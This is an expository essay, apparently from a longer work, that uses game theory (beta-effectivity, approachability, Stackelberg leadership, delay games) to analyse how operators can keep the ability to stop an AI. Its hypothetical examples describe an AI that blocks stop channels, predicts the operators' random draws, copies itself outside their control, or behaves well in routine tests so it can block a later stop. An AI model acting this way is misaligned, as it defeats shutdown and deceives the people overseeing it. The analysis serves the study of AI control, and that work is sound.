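Blackwell's theorem helps to explain why Aumann's work on repeated games led to beta-effectivity. In Aumann's three-player example, the coalition of players 1 and 2 is beta-effective but not alpha-effective for giving each member a payoff of at least 0. Depending on player 3's action, the coalition's first joint action either transfers 1 unit of payoff from player 2 to player 1 or changes nothing, and its second either transfers 1 unit from player 1 to player 2 or changes nothing.

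In repeated play, the coalition can switch between the two actions. It uses the first until player 1's total reaches 1, then the second until that total returns to 0, and repeats. Player 1's total is always 0 or 1 and player 2's is always 0 or −1, so both average 0 in the long run, whatever player 3 does.

The same is true of any coalition that wants a minimum average payoff for each member. The payoff lists that meet these minimums form a closed convex set, and the coalition satisfies Blackwell's condition exactly when it is beta-effective for those minimums in Aumann's sense. So in an endlessly repeated game, beta-effectivity describes what a coalition can secure for its members. Aumann used this connection in 1959 in *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (reprinted in 2025), which has a section on approachability and excludability before the main theorem.

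*Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) summarises that theorem. A payoff list is "acceptable" if, for every coalition, the other players can prevent its members from all getting more. A game's acceptable payoffs are exactly the strong equilibrium payoffs of the same game repeated endlessly. They also make up the beta-core, which is how Aumann later arrived at the link to strong equilibria mentioned earlier.

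The theorem depends on what it means for a coalition to gain by deviating from an arrangement, and Aumann considers two definitions. Under the looser one, a coalition gains if there is some chance that its members' average payoffs are higher by at least a fixed amount infinitely often. The stricter one requires certainty that their average payoffs are always higher from some point on. Both definitions lead to the same set of payoffs.

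For humans facing an AI, this result concerns which arrangements last, not what humans can enforce alone. Unlike effectivity, it depends on what everyone wants. If the humans act as one player with one payoff and the AI is the only other player, alpha and beta coincide under lotteries, so the choice of core makes no difference. The choice can matter if two operators have different interests, because one of them might do better by joining with the AI. Some games have no acceptable payoffs, so no arrangement in them is safe from every coalition.

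### When the AI sees each draw

A lottery doesn't protect the operators if the AI can see its draws, even over many rounds. An AI that sees every command before it blocks a channel can prevent a clean stop in every daily test, which keeps the average rate of clean stops at zero. In terms of Blackwell's theorem, the AI has an extra option in each round, "block whichever channel the operators use", and no lottery protects them against it.

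The operators who book reviewers don't need to hide their bookings. An AI that sees each booking can make it wrong for that day, by making a routine request when they have booked a reviewer and a risky one when they haven't. But the operators correct the error the next day, so the totals never differ by more than one. Their strategy isn't random, so they have no random draw to keep secret. The same is true of the coalition in Aumann's example.

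We can tell the two cases apart by applying Blackwell's theorem to rounds in which the humans act first and the AI sees their action. The humans can then approach C exactly when, for every weighted combination of their goals, a single action achieves the required level without randomising. The operators with two stop channels have no such action for a clean-stop rate of ½, because the AI can reduce the rate to zero whichever channel they choose.

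Humans may also randomise for reasons other than secrecy. Aumann gives an example in which player 1 can take a payoff of 2, leaving 1 for player 2, or let player 2 choose between giving 6 to player 1 and keeping 6. If player 2 tosses a coin, both get 3 on average. Player 2 could equally well announce that the two results will alternate, since the purpose is to divide the gains. A team could share a scarce resource with a cooperative AI in this way, even if the AI saw the whole schedule.

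### When a failure is irreversible

A long-run average is a poor measure when one failure can do lasting harm. A single failure in a million tests changes the average by a millionth, even if the AI uses that failure to copy itself to a computer outside the operators' control. Blackwell's theorem also assumes that the humans can play the same game again after every result, which they can't do if a failed command lets the AI disable both channels.

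Suppose that each failed stop command has a probability h of leading to such an irreversible failure, and that otherwise the operators can try again. If the AI predicts each draw correctly with probability q, an attempt succeeds with probability 1 − q and ends in irreversible failure with probability qh. The operators therefore get a clean stop before it is too late with probability

(1 − q) / (1 − q + qh)

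| How often the AI predicts the draw | Failures are harmless (h = 0) | One failure in ten is irreversible (h = 0.1) | Every failure is irreversible (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the column for harmless failures, imperfect prediction only delays the operators, and only perfect prediction stops them for good. When failures can be irreversible, every improvement in prediction lowers the operators' chance of ever getting a clean stop. An AI that predicts 99 percent of the draws is then almost as dangerous as one that predicts them all, although it would be harmless in the long run if failures were harmless.

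More channels help if they make prediction harder. With a hundred equally likely channels and an AI that knows only the odds, the operators succeed with probability 0.99, even if the first failure is final. If a 1 percent risk of losing control is too high, they have to cut the power immediately and accept the damage, or build a system that lets them use every channel at the same time.

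## Does it matter whether the AI sees one action or the whole plan?

An AI that has read the humans' plan knows what they will do only if their action doesn't depend on its own. Suppose the operators in the stop-channel example write down one of two plans in January, and the AI reads it before choosing a block in June:

- "We will use channel 1."
- "We will wait until the AI has blocked a channel and then use the other one."

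The AI can defeat the fixed plan by blocking channel 1, so operators who adopt it can't guarantee the clean stop. It can't defeat the contingent plan, because whichever channel it blocks, the operators will use the other. Both plans are five months old, and the AI knows each in full. But under the contingent plan, the operators see which channel is blocked before they send the command, so they move second even though they settled their plan long before the AI acted.

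### Why a contingent plan keeps its guarantee

Let f be a contingent plan, with f(b) as its reply to the AI's action b. It guarantees a set X if

∀b: o(f(b), b) ∈ X

This condition covers every b, including the one the AI would choose after reading f, so letting the AI read the plan can't break the guarantee.

Each cell below lists the outcomes that can follow from one of the operators' nine contingent plans.

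| Reply if the AI blocks channel 1 | Channel 1 if it blocks 2 | Channel 2 if it blocks 2 | Cut the power if it blocks 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | {s, r} | {r} | {r, d} |
| Channel 2 | {s} | {s, r} | {s, d} |
| Cut the power | {s, d} | {r, d} | {d} |

The three fixed plans, which prescribe the same action against either block, lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. They guarantee only {s, r} or {d}, the operators' smallest alpha sets. In the other six plans, the action depends on the block, and one of these plans guarantees {s}.

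Reading the plan can still help the AI choose among the outcomes in a cell. Suppose the operators plan to use channel 2 if the AI blocks channel 1, and to cut the power if it blocks channel 2. This plan guarantees an outcome in {s, d}, but an AI that has read it can cause damage every time by blocking channel 2. Before operators publish a plan, they should check that they can accept every outcome in its cell.

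The operators also have to see which channel is actually blocked. If the AI controls the display that shows this, it can block channel 2 and make the display show channel 1. Operators who follow the plan then use channel 2, and the system keeps running. No plan based on this display can guarantee a clean stop, because the display can show either channel regardless of which one is blocked. The guarantee also fails if the AI can move the block after the operators send the command, because the AI then moves second.

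### Reading the order off the information

Game theorists usually draw a game with several moves as a tree, which builds the order of play into the description. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen developed an alternative that starts from what each decision maker knows. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2020) adapts it to games.

The description begins with a list of every combination of decisions and chance events. Each decision maker's information divides this list into groups of combinations they can't tell apart. A strategy prescribes one decision for each group.

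The stop-channel example has six combinations of actions, since the operators have three actions and the AI has two. If the operators see the AI's block, they can sort the combinations into two groups, one for each block. If the AI sees nothing, it can't tell any of the six apart, so they form a single group. The operators' decision can then depend on the AI's, but the AI's can't depend on theirs, so we can tell that the AI moves first and the operators second without knowing when either acted.

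If neither side sees the other's decision, neither counts as moving first. Heymann and colleagues point out that a game tree would have to put one of them first arbitrarily. The engineer in the hide-or-run example is in this situation if she sets out an hour before the AI decides and it doesn't see her go.

Without a tree to follow, we find the outcome by solving a set of equations, one for each decision maker, which say that the decision is what the strategy prescribes given the information. If each side's decision can depend on the other's, these equations may have no solution, one solution or several. Suppose the operators follow their earlier rule of using the open channel:

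| AI's rule | Combinations that satisfy both rules |
|---|---|
| Block the channel the operators use | None |
| Block the channel the operators don't use | Two: channel 1 with block 2, and channel 2 with block 1 |
| Block channel 1 | One: channel 2 with block 1 |

Witsenhausen calls a description "solvable" if, for every outcome of chance, each combination of strategies leads to exactly one result. He proved that a description is solvable whenever its information is "causal", which roughly means that the decision makers can act in some order without anyone needing to know a decision that hasn't been made yet. A description in which both sides see each other's decision is not causal, and the table shows that it isn't solvable either. Witsenhausen also found a description that is solvable but not causal, so solvability doesn't prove that someone moves first.

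The second mover in an oversight procedure is therefore the party whose choice can depend on the other's, regardless of the time stamps on their plans.

### Seeing each action or knowing the whole strategy

In a game with many rounds, a strategy also covers actions in later rounds and in situations that may never arise. According to Proposition 4 of Newman and colleagues, knowing the operators' whole strategy gives an AI no more power to force two common kinds of goals than seeing each action as they take it. "Next" goals concern the state after one round, for example that the system halts. "Until" goals require one condition to hold until another comes true, for example that the system stays in its sandbox until an inspector arrives.

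In the ordered formulas described earlier, each player sees the actions already taken in the current round. Newman and colleagues show that the same formulas are true if each player instead knows the earlier players' entire strategies, which may depend on everything that has happened so far.

We can see why in a game where the operators act first in every round and the AI sees their action before it replies. If we count each action as a separate move, this is a turn-taking game, so one of two things must be true:

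- The AI can force its goal by watching the operators' actions. It then has no need to know their strategy.
- The operators can prevent the AI from reaching its goal. They then have a strategy that prescribes one action for each state and works against everything the AI might do, including anything it would do after reading the strategy.

Newman and colleagues sketch a proof for any number of players in any order, using work by Fabio Mogavero and colleagues on "behavioural" strategies. Here, a behavioural strategy is one whose choices depend only on what other players have actually done so far. (Elsewhere in game theory, the term usually means a strategy that randomises separately at each move.) Such strategies are enough in the one-goal fragment of Strategy Logic, where a formula consists of quantifiers over strategies followed by a single goal. The goal can be any statement in linear temporal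 logic, a language for describing sequences of states, so the result also covers goals such as "the system halts again and again, forever".

The result means that if the operators have any strategy that withstands an AI that sees each action, they also have one that withstands an AI that has read the whole strategy. They still have to choose such a strategy, because other plans may not be safe to reveal.

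### Goals that compare two courses of events

Knowing the whole strategy does help when a goal compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. This example is adapted from *Dependences in Strategy Logic* (Gardy, Bouyer and Markey, 2017). A dispatcher sends a request to either an AI or a human reviewer, and whoever receives it approves or rejects it. The reviewer wants to make the same decision the AI would have made, so that the outcome doesn't depend on where the dispatcher sends the request.

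If the human has read the AI's strategy, she can copy the decision it would have made. If she only sees what the others have done, she knows the request came to her, but the AI hasn't made a decision for her to copy.

Strategy Logic can express her goal because a formula can use the same strategies in more than one course of events. Let y be the AI's strategy, z the reviewer's, and x and x′ two strategies for the dispatcher:

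∀y ∃z ∀x ∀x′: x leads to approval, or x′ leads to rejection

If the AI and the reviewer would both approve, every x leads to approval. If both would reject, every x′ leads to rejection. The statement holds in both cases. If they would decide differently, we can pick an x that leads to rejection and an x′ that leads to approval, so the statement fails. The statement is therefore true exactly when the reviewer can always match the AI.

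The formula has two goals, one for each strategy of the dispatcher. Under the usual reading of Strategy Logic, z may depend on all of y, so the formula is true. Under what Gardy and colleagues call the "elementary" reading, z may depend only on what y does along the actual course of events, and the formula is false. They prove that the two readings agree on formulas with one goal but can differ once a formula joins several goals with "and" or with "or", which contradicts an earlier published claim.

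The rule that one side can prevent whatever the other can't force also fails here. A reviewer who sees only actions can't guarantee a match, but the AI can't guarantee a mismatch either, because she may happen to decide as the AI would have. So the formula and its negation are both false under the elementary reading. Gardy and colleagues avoid this problem for a large class of formulas by letting each strategy also depend on the moves made at earlier steps under all the other strategies, including strategies that come later in the formula.

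People would need to make a similar comparison to check that an AI behaves the same way whether or not a monitor is running. However long they watched it with the monitor on, they wouldn't learn what it would have done with the monitor off, but they could learn this by reading its strategy.

### Delay games

Sometimes an AI can see what the operators will do several days from now, for instance because they queue their commands. Frederick Hosch and Lawrence Landweber introduced delay games to study this kind of foresight. Klein and Zimmermann (2014), in *How Much Lookahead is Needed to Win Infinite Games?*, describe them as games in which an input player and an output player each produce an endless sequence of letters, and a rule determines which pairs of sequences the output player wins.

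In the simplest kind of delay game, the output player sees a certain number of input letters, called her lookahead, before she picks her first letter, and one more before each later pick. With a lookahead of one, she moves second in every round. With a larger lookahead, she also sees letters for future rounds, which the input player can no longer change.

Suppose the AI needs two days to prepare a block, so a block that it starts preparing on Monday takes effect on Wednesday. The operators send one command a day, and the AI wants to block every command from Wednesday on. This is a version of an example from Klein and Zimmermann in which the output player has to copy the input sequence two positions early. If the queue always contains the commands for today and the next two days, the AI has a lookahead of three and can succeed:

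| Day | Queue the AI can read | Block it starts preparing | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Mon 1, Tue 1, Wed 2 | Channel 2 | Wednesday |
| Tuesday | Tue 1, Wed 2, Thu 1 | Channel 1 | Thursday |
| Wednesday | Wed 2, Thu 1, Fri 2 | Channel 2 | Friday |

If the queue is one day shorter, the AI has to start preparing Wednesday's block before the operators choose Wednesday's command. Operators who see it preparing to block channel 2 can choose channel 1. By doing this every day, they can get every command through, whereas the AI can block every command if it sees one day further ahead.

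Reading a plan also differs from seeing future moves in this example. If the operators alternate between the channels, an AI that has read this plan knows every future command and doesn't need a queue. If their plan is "for each day, choose the channel that the AI isn't preparing to block", the AI can know the plan and still not know Wednesday's command on Monday, because that command depends on what the AI does on Monday. Foresight can therefore help with a single goal even though knowledge of a strategy can't, because a command in the queue is already fixed, while a strategy may react to the AI. If the operators could cancel queued commands, the queue would no longer give the AI this foresight.

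### How much foresight is enough?

In some games, no finite amount of foresight is enough for the AI to guarantee a win. Suppose the AI must permanently disable one of two channels on the first day, and the operators may wait as long as they like before sending their only command. The AI wins if they use the disabled channel or never send a command. If the AI can read the queue for the next hundred days, the operators can leave those days empty, see which channel the AI disables and then use the other one. The same method works against any finite lookahead. Klein and Zimmermann use a game of this form to show that the output player (here, the AI) can lose with every finite lookahead.

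For many rules, however, there is a limit beyond which more lookahead can't help. Klein and Zimmermann study rules that a finite automaton can check. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads the two players' letters one pair at a time. If the output player can win with any amount of lookahead, the amounts in this table are enough:

| How the output player wins | Sufficient lookahead |
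|---|---|
| By meeting a condition that is settled within k rounds | k |
| By getting an automaton with n states to a target state | 2ⁿ |
| By satisfying a "parity" condition on an automaton with n states and c different labels | 2^(n²c + 1) |

In a parity condition, each state has a number, and the output player wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Every rule in this class can be written as a parity condition. An earlier result by Michael Holtmann, Łukasz Kaiser and Wolfgang Thomas gave a doubly exponential limit, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

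These limits can be far higher than necessary. In the example with the two-day preparation time, an automaton has to store the two blocks that the AI has started to prepare, which takes eight states, including a starting state and a failure state. With two labels, the general limit is 2¹²⁹, but a lookahead of three is enough.

In other games, exponential lookahead really is necessary. Klein and Zimmermann construct one in which the input player writes numbers from 1 to n, and the output player has to name a number j at the start. She wins if j appears twice in the input with no larger number in between. For n = 3, the input player can begin with

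1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1

No number has appeared twice in this way yet. If the output player has to name j after seeing only these seven entries, the input player can repeat a different number forever and win. An eighth entry would always complete such a pair, and the output player could name that number and win. In general, with n numbers to choose from, the longest sequence without a pair has 2ⁿ − 1 entries, so each additional number to choose from roughly doubles the foresight the output player needs.

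It can also be hard to compute how much lookahead a particular game requires. An exhaustive search finds the smallest sufficient lookahead in doubly exponential time, and Zimmermann's algorithm approximates it in exponential time (*Approximating the Minimal Lookahead Needed to Win Infinite Games*, 2020).

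## When does moving first help instead of hurt?

Moving first helps if the other side will respond in a way that suits the first mover while pursuing its own aims. This benefit doesn't appear in what humans can guarantee, so we have to compare that with what they can expect from an AI whose aims they know.

### A game in which the leader gains

Suppose an AI system chooses between a small job and a large one, and its operators choose whether to grant it extra machine time. A small job is worth 2 to the operators and a large job is worth 4, and granting extra time lowers their payoff by 1. The AI scores 1 if its job fits the machine time it gets, and 0 if the job overruns or leaves time unused. Each cell lists the operators' payoff first.

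| Operators' action | AI takes the small job | AI takes the large job |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold extra time | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Grant extra time | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both sides choose at once, the operators withhold the time, because they do better that way whichever job the AI takes. An AI that works this out takes the small job, so the operators get 2. They also get 2 if the AI moves first, for the same reason.

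In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits first, and the other (the follower) sees that choice and replies. If the operators lead and grant the extra time, the AI takes the large job and the operators get 3.

They can do even better with a lottery. If they withhold the time with probability p, the AI's expected score is p from the small job and 1 − p from the large one, so the large job is an optimal choice for it as long as p is at most ½. The operators then get 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p on average, which reaches its maximum of 3.5 at p = ½.

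At even odds, the AI scores the same with either job, so the 3.5 depends on how the AI breaks the tie. Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, model regulators and AI firms as leader and follower. They assume "optimistic" tie-breaking, in which a follower with equally good options picks the one the leader prefers. The operators can avoid relying on this assumption by withholding the time with probability 0.49. The AI then strictly prefers the large job, and the operators get 3.49.

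The lottery helps the operators only if the AI knows the odds but not the result of the draw. If the AI saw each result before choosing a job, it would fit the job to the time, and the even lottery would give the operators 2 or 3 with equal probability. Their average would be 2.5, which is less than they get by simply granting the time.

### Why the guarantee doesn't rise

The operators can guarantee 2 by withholding the time. They can't guarantee more in either order, since the AI can always take the small job. So the order of moves doesn't change the payoff they can guarantee, although it does change the payoff they can expect, which rises from 2 to 3.5.

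To get the higher payoff, they have to give up part of the guarantee:

| Operators' commitment | AI maximises its score | AI takes whichever job is worse for the operators |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 2 | 2 |
| Grant | 3 | 1 |
| Even lottery | 3.5, if ties go their way | 1.5 |

Suppose the operators think the AI maximises its score with probability r and is otherwise hostile. The even lottery gives them 1.5 + 2r on average, which beats 2 if r is above ¼. Granting the time outright gives 1 + 2r, which beats 2 only if r is above ½. Operators who care only about the average can therefore justify the lottery even if they think the AI is probably hostile.

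### How general the advantage is

The leader's advantage isn't specific to this table. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that a leader who can commit to a lottery over her actions does at least as well as in a Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided that the follower breaks ties in her favor. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions by lottery and tells each player only their own part, and no player gains by disobeying.

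The proof for the Nash equilibrium takes one step. The leader can commit to her equilibrium lottery, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best reply to it. For a correlated equilibrium, we can argue as follows:

1. Take any action the mediator might recommend to the follower. Given that recommendation, each of the leader's actions has a certain probability.
2. The recommended action is a best reply to these odds, because otherwise the follower would disobey.
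3. The leader's payoff in the equilibrium is an average over all recommendations, so at least one recommendation gives her at least that much.
4. She commits to the odds that go with this recommendation.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that a leader can compute her best lottery in polynomial time if there is one follower with known preferences. For each possible reply, she finds her best lottery among those that make the reply optimal for the follower, and then she picks the best of these lotteries. In the machine-time example, the small job is optimal for the AI if p is at least ½, and the operators can then get at most 2, at p = 1. The large job is optimal for the AI if p is at most ½, and the operators can then get up to 3.5.

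*Commitment to Correlated Strategies* merges these separate calculations into one and derives von Stengel and Zamir's result from it. Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that finding the best lottery is NP-hard with three or more players, or if the follower may have any of several sets of preferences. Operators who don't know which of many goals their AI has would face the second of these hard cases.

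Moving first no longer helps when the operators' interests and the AI's are exactly opposed. By the minimax theorem, operators who randomize and announce their odds in advance do no better in that case than if both sides chose at once. If they commit to a single action instead, they may do worse, as in the stop-channel example. Moving first helps only if the AI has a reason of its own to respond in a way the operators like.

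The AI also has to learn what the operators have committed to. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) explains that researchers treat the defender in a security game as a leader because an attacker can watch her many times and work out how likely she is to take each action. If the attacker can't observe her, an equilibrium of the simultaneous game describes the situation better. Conitzer proposes solution concepts for cases in between, where the attacker observes only some of her behaviour. An AI might learn from its logs how often operators grant machine time, but not how they choose between stop channels.

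### What a little noise does

The leader in the examples so far benefits from the follower seeing her move. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees can eliminate the whole advantage.

Suppose the AI receives a message about whether the operators have granted the time, and the message is wrong with probability ε. If the AI is certain that they have granted it, it treats the message "withheld" as an error and takes the large job anyway. The operators then do better by withholding the time, since they get 4 instead of 3, so there is no equilibrium in which they are certain to grant it. However small ε is, the only equilibrium in which neither side randomizes is the one where the operators withhold the time and the AI takes the small job regardless of the message.

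Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out lotteries. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give all the equilibria of a game that is equivalent to the machine-time example, with the leader's payoffs multiplied by 1.6. In the terms of our example, they are:

| How often the operators grant the time | AI takes the large job after "granted" | AI takes the large job after "withheld" | Operators' payoff, ε = 1% | Operators' payoff, ε = 10% |
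|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | Never | 2 | 2 |
| With probability ε | With probability 1/(2 − 4ε) | Never | 2.01 | 2.13 |
| With probability 1 − ε | Always | With probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) | 2.99 | 2.88 |

In the bottom row, the operators get almost all of the 3 they would get from a visible commitment to grant the time. The AI takes "withheld" seriously here because the operators do sometimes withhold the time, exactly often enough that the message is as likely to be true as false. As the noise goes to zero, this equilibrium approaches the result with perfect observation. Van Damme and Hurkens also propose a theory of how players select among equilibria, under which they select this one.

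Huck and Müller tested the game on 120 economics students in Berlin, who played five rounds with a new partner each time. With 1 percent noise, the number of leaders who made the advantageous commitment rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10 percent noise, it rose from 7 to 14, and in a further session of ten rounds it rose from 3 out of 11 to 9. Followers mostly trusted the message, acting as if it were false in only 16 of the 212 cases where it indicated the advantageous commitment, and leaders learned that they could rely on this. An AI that has worked through Bagwell's argument might be less trusting than the students, so operators shouldn't assume that it will respond the same way.

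Later work supports both sides. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise has a close counterpart when the noise is small. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, describes a situation where this fails, in which the leader has to buy something from a supplier who sets the price before she can act, as operators might have to buy machine time from a cloud provider.

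Besides noise, even a small penalty for observing the leader's move can remove her advantage in many standard games, according to *The Fragility of Commitment*. A follower who is sure what the leader has done won't accept the penalty to check, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to keep to her commitment. The advantage returns if players only tend towards better choices instead of always making the best one. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that it can also survive among fully rational players if the follower can choose how precisely to observe, with a larger penalty for more precision.

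Noise has the opposite effect when the opponent wants the operators to fail, because an AI that misreads some of the stop commands lets some of them through. The operators should therefore make their commitment as clear as possible in the machine-time example and their choice of channel as hard to read as possible in the stop-channel example. In both examples, noise doesn't affect what they can guarantee without relying on what the AI observes, such as the payoff of 2 or a stop by cutting the power.

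### An AI that shares the humans' aim

Now suppose the AI in the stop-channel example also wants the system to halt cleanly. It still has to occupy one of the channels, say for its own data traffic, and a stop command fails if it goes through that channel. Both sides score 1 for a clean stop and 0 otherwise:

| Operators' action | AI occupies channel 1 | AI occupies channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop channel 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
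| Stop channel 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Even when the human and the AI want the same thing, they may pick the same channel if neither knows what the other will do. If either side chooses by coin toss, this happens half the time. A cooperative AI that sees the command first can move its traffic to the other channel, which raises the chance of a clean stop from ½ to 1. If the AI is obstructive, letting it see the command first lowers the chance from ½ to 0.

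If the operators agreed on a convention, such as always using channel 1, they could get the same benefit without being observed. But an obstructive AI that knows the convention can exploit it just as easily.

Let r now be the probability that the AI is cooperative. Showing the choice gives a clean stop with probability r, and a secret coin toss gives one with probability ½, so showing it is better if r is above ½. With a hundred channels of which the AI occupies one, a secret random choice works 99 percent of the time, so the operators should show it only if r is above 0.99. If the AI instead occupied 99 of the hundred, a secret choice would work only 1 percent of the time, and showing it would be better if r were above 0.01.

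Observation can also help the players find the best of several good results. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games*, give an example in which two players both receive the number in the cell:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Centre | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 8 | 0 | −10 |

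The game has three equilibria without lotteries, worth 10, 8 and 2. If the players choose at the same time and one aims for the 10 while the other aims for the 8, they both get −10. If one player moves first, she chooses the top row, the other replies with the right column, and both get 10. Without relying on the other player, the first mover can guarantee herself only 0, by choosing the centre row.

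Sometimes both sides do better if a particular side leads. In another table from Liu and colleagues, we can think of player 1 as sharing or grabbing and player 2 as investing or holding back. If player 2 invests, sharing gives each of them 40, while grabbing gives player 1 80 and player 2 nothing. If player 2 holds back, sharing gives both nothing and grabbing gives each 20. Player 1 gets more by grabbing whatever player 2 does, so player 2 holds back and they get 20 each, whether they move at the same time or player 2 leads. But if player 1 leads, it commits to sharing, player 2 invests, and both get 40. An AI that could take advantage of humans may therefore also gain from committing first.

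### The race to commit first

According to Huck and Müller, Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a commitment must be irreversible and reliably communicated to be useful. In the machine-time example, the operators would want to take back the extra time once the AI has started the large job, because this would raise their payoff from 3 to 4. An AI that expects this takes the small job. The operators could prevent this by paying for the time in advance with no refund.

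If leading is valuable, both sides may try to do it. Suppose the operators and the AI disagree about who controls a shared resource, and each can insist or yield:

| Operators' action | AI yields | AI insists |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Insist | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

This is the game of Chicken. The side that first commits to insisting gets 4, because the other side then does better by yielding. If both commit before learning that the other has, both get 0. Suppose the operators think there is a probability x that the AI has already committed to insisting, and that it will otherwise yield. They expect 4(1 − x) from insisting and 3 − x from yielding, so insisting is better if x is below ⅓. If each side thinks the probability that the other has committed is below ⅓, both will therefore commit and get 0, the worst possible result.

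Daniel Kokotajlo's post *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that advanced AI systems could get caught in commitment races. The argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them "bullies" because they threaten whoever is likely to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats. An agent is in the weaker position if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own choice.

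In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying to demand more than you would get under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Years later they meet, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war, although both only wanted to protect themselves.

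Kokotajlo considers three objections. The first is that an intelligent agent might foresee such a result and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes agents to commit before they have thought enough to know which commitments are good. The second is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that an AI might make its threats more credible by changing its own code to bind itself, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. The third is that an AI foolish enough to rush into such commitments would fall for other bad arguments too, and so couldn't do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it, and isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

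The results on noisy and costly observation suggest another objection, which is that committing early doesn't help if the other side can't see the commitment or doesn't bother to check. This makes a race to commit first less likely between agents that can't inspect each other, but the objection is weak if they can easily read each other's code.

A contingent plan may also remove the reason to race. Suppose the AI adopts the rule "insist if the operators insist, and yield if they yield". Operators who know this rule get 0 if they insist and 3 if they yield, so they yield, and both sides get 3. But the rule works only if the operators learn of it before they commit, and if both sides agree on what counts as insisting. In Kokotajlo's example, the two AIs also have contingent plans, but they fight because they disagree about what counts as insisting.

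The operators can also protect themselves without winning the race. They can guarantee a payoff of 2 by yielding, and they lose this guarantee only if they commit to insisting. Anything that limits the harm an insistent AI can do to them raises this guarantee without starting a race.

### Which assumptions justify which measures

Whether operators should show their choice, hide it or announce their odds depends on what they can assume about the AI's aims:

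| Assumption about the AI | Measure | Result if the assumption is true | Result if the AI is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Withhold the machine time | At least 2 | 2 |
| It maximises a known score | Announce that they will withhold the time with probability 0.49, and hide the draw | 3.49 | 1.49 |
| It wants a clean stop | Show which channel they will use | Clean stop every time | No clean stop |
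| It wants to prevent a clean stop | Choose a channel by a secret coin toss | Clean stop half the time | Clean stop half the time |

There is a good case for relying on the AI's aims when mistakes do little harm. Operators who withhold the machine time from a score-maximising AI a thousand times give up about 1,490 units of payoff to guard against something that never happens. Operators who grant the time and turn out to be wrong about the AI lose about half a unit per job until they notice, and they can then go back to withholding it.

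The case against it is strongest when a single failure could be irreversible, because the operators may not get a chance to correct their estimate of r. A good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. An AI that intends to block an important stop command has reason to leave the channel open in routine tests, so its record may look the same as a cooperative AI's.

Operators can sometimes benefit from the AI's cooperation without depending on it entirely. Suppose they show the AI which channel they will use and cut the power if the command fails, and a stop with damage is worth ½ to them. They get 1 if the AI cooperates and ½ if it obstructs them, where obstruction would leave them with 0 if they couldn't cut the power. If they instead choose the channel by a secret coin toss and cut the power after a failure, they get ¾ on average against an obstructive AI. Showing the choice is still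 better only if r, the probability that the AI cooperates, is above ½, but being wrong about the AI now lowers their average payoff by ¼ instead of ½. This works only if the AI can't do something worse between the failed command and the power cut.

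## What happens when people face machines that predict or adapt to them?

When a machine's interests are opposed to theirs, people do worse if it sees their choice, and somewhat worse if it can only predict that choice. When the interests partly overlap, the result depends on how the machine adapts, and people can come out ahead. Most of the evidence comes from games with small stakes, in which the machine has few options. We can't tell from these studies how people would fare against a machine with many options when a mistake could be irreversible.

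### A robot that sees the hand

Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa (2015) report in *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* that a robot hand at the University of Tokyo always wins at rock-paper-scissors. A camera reads the shape of the human hand every 2 milliseconds, and the robot forms whichever shape beats it. A person takes about 60 milliseconds to change hand shape. The robot starts about 30 milliseconds after the person does and finishes within another 30, so both hands are ready at about the same time. The delay is too short for people to see, so they think they are playing a simultaneous game.

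In rock-paper-scissors, each of the player's three actions can lead to a win, a draw or a loss, so the player is alpha-effective only for the trivial set of all three results. The player is beta-effective for each result on its own, which means that every result the player might want is contested. In a simultaneous game, a player who secretly picks an action at random, with equal chances, wins with probability ⅓ and avoids losing with probability ⅔. Against the robot, both probabilities fall to zero. A player who is free to refuse the game has something like the power switch in the stop-channel example, but refusing is not an action within the game.

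Katsuki and colleagues don't report how many people played or how many rounds they played, so the 100 percent winning rate describes how the system works more than a measured frequency. IBTimes UK later reported that the robot hadn't lost a round since 2013 and could by then form its shape in 20 milliseconds.

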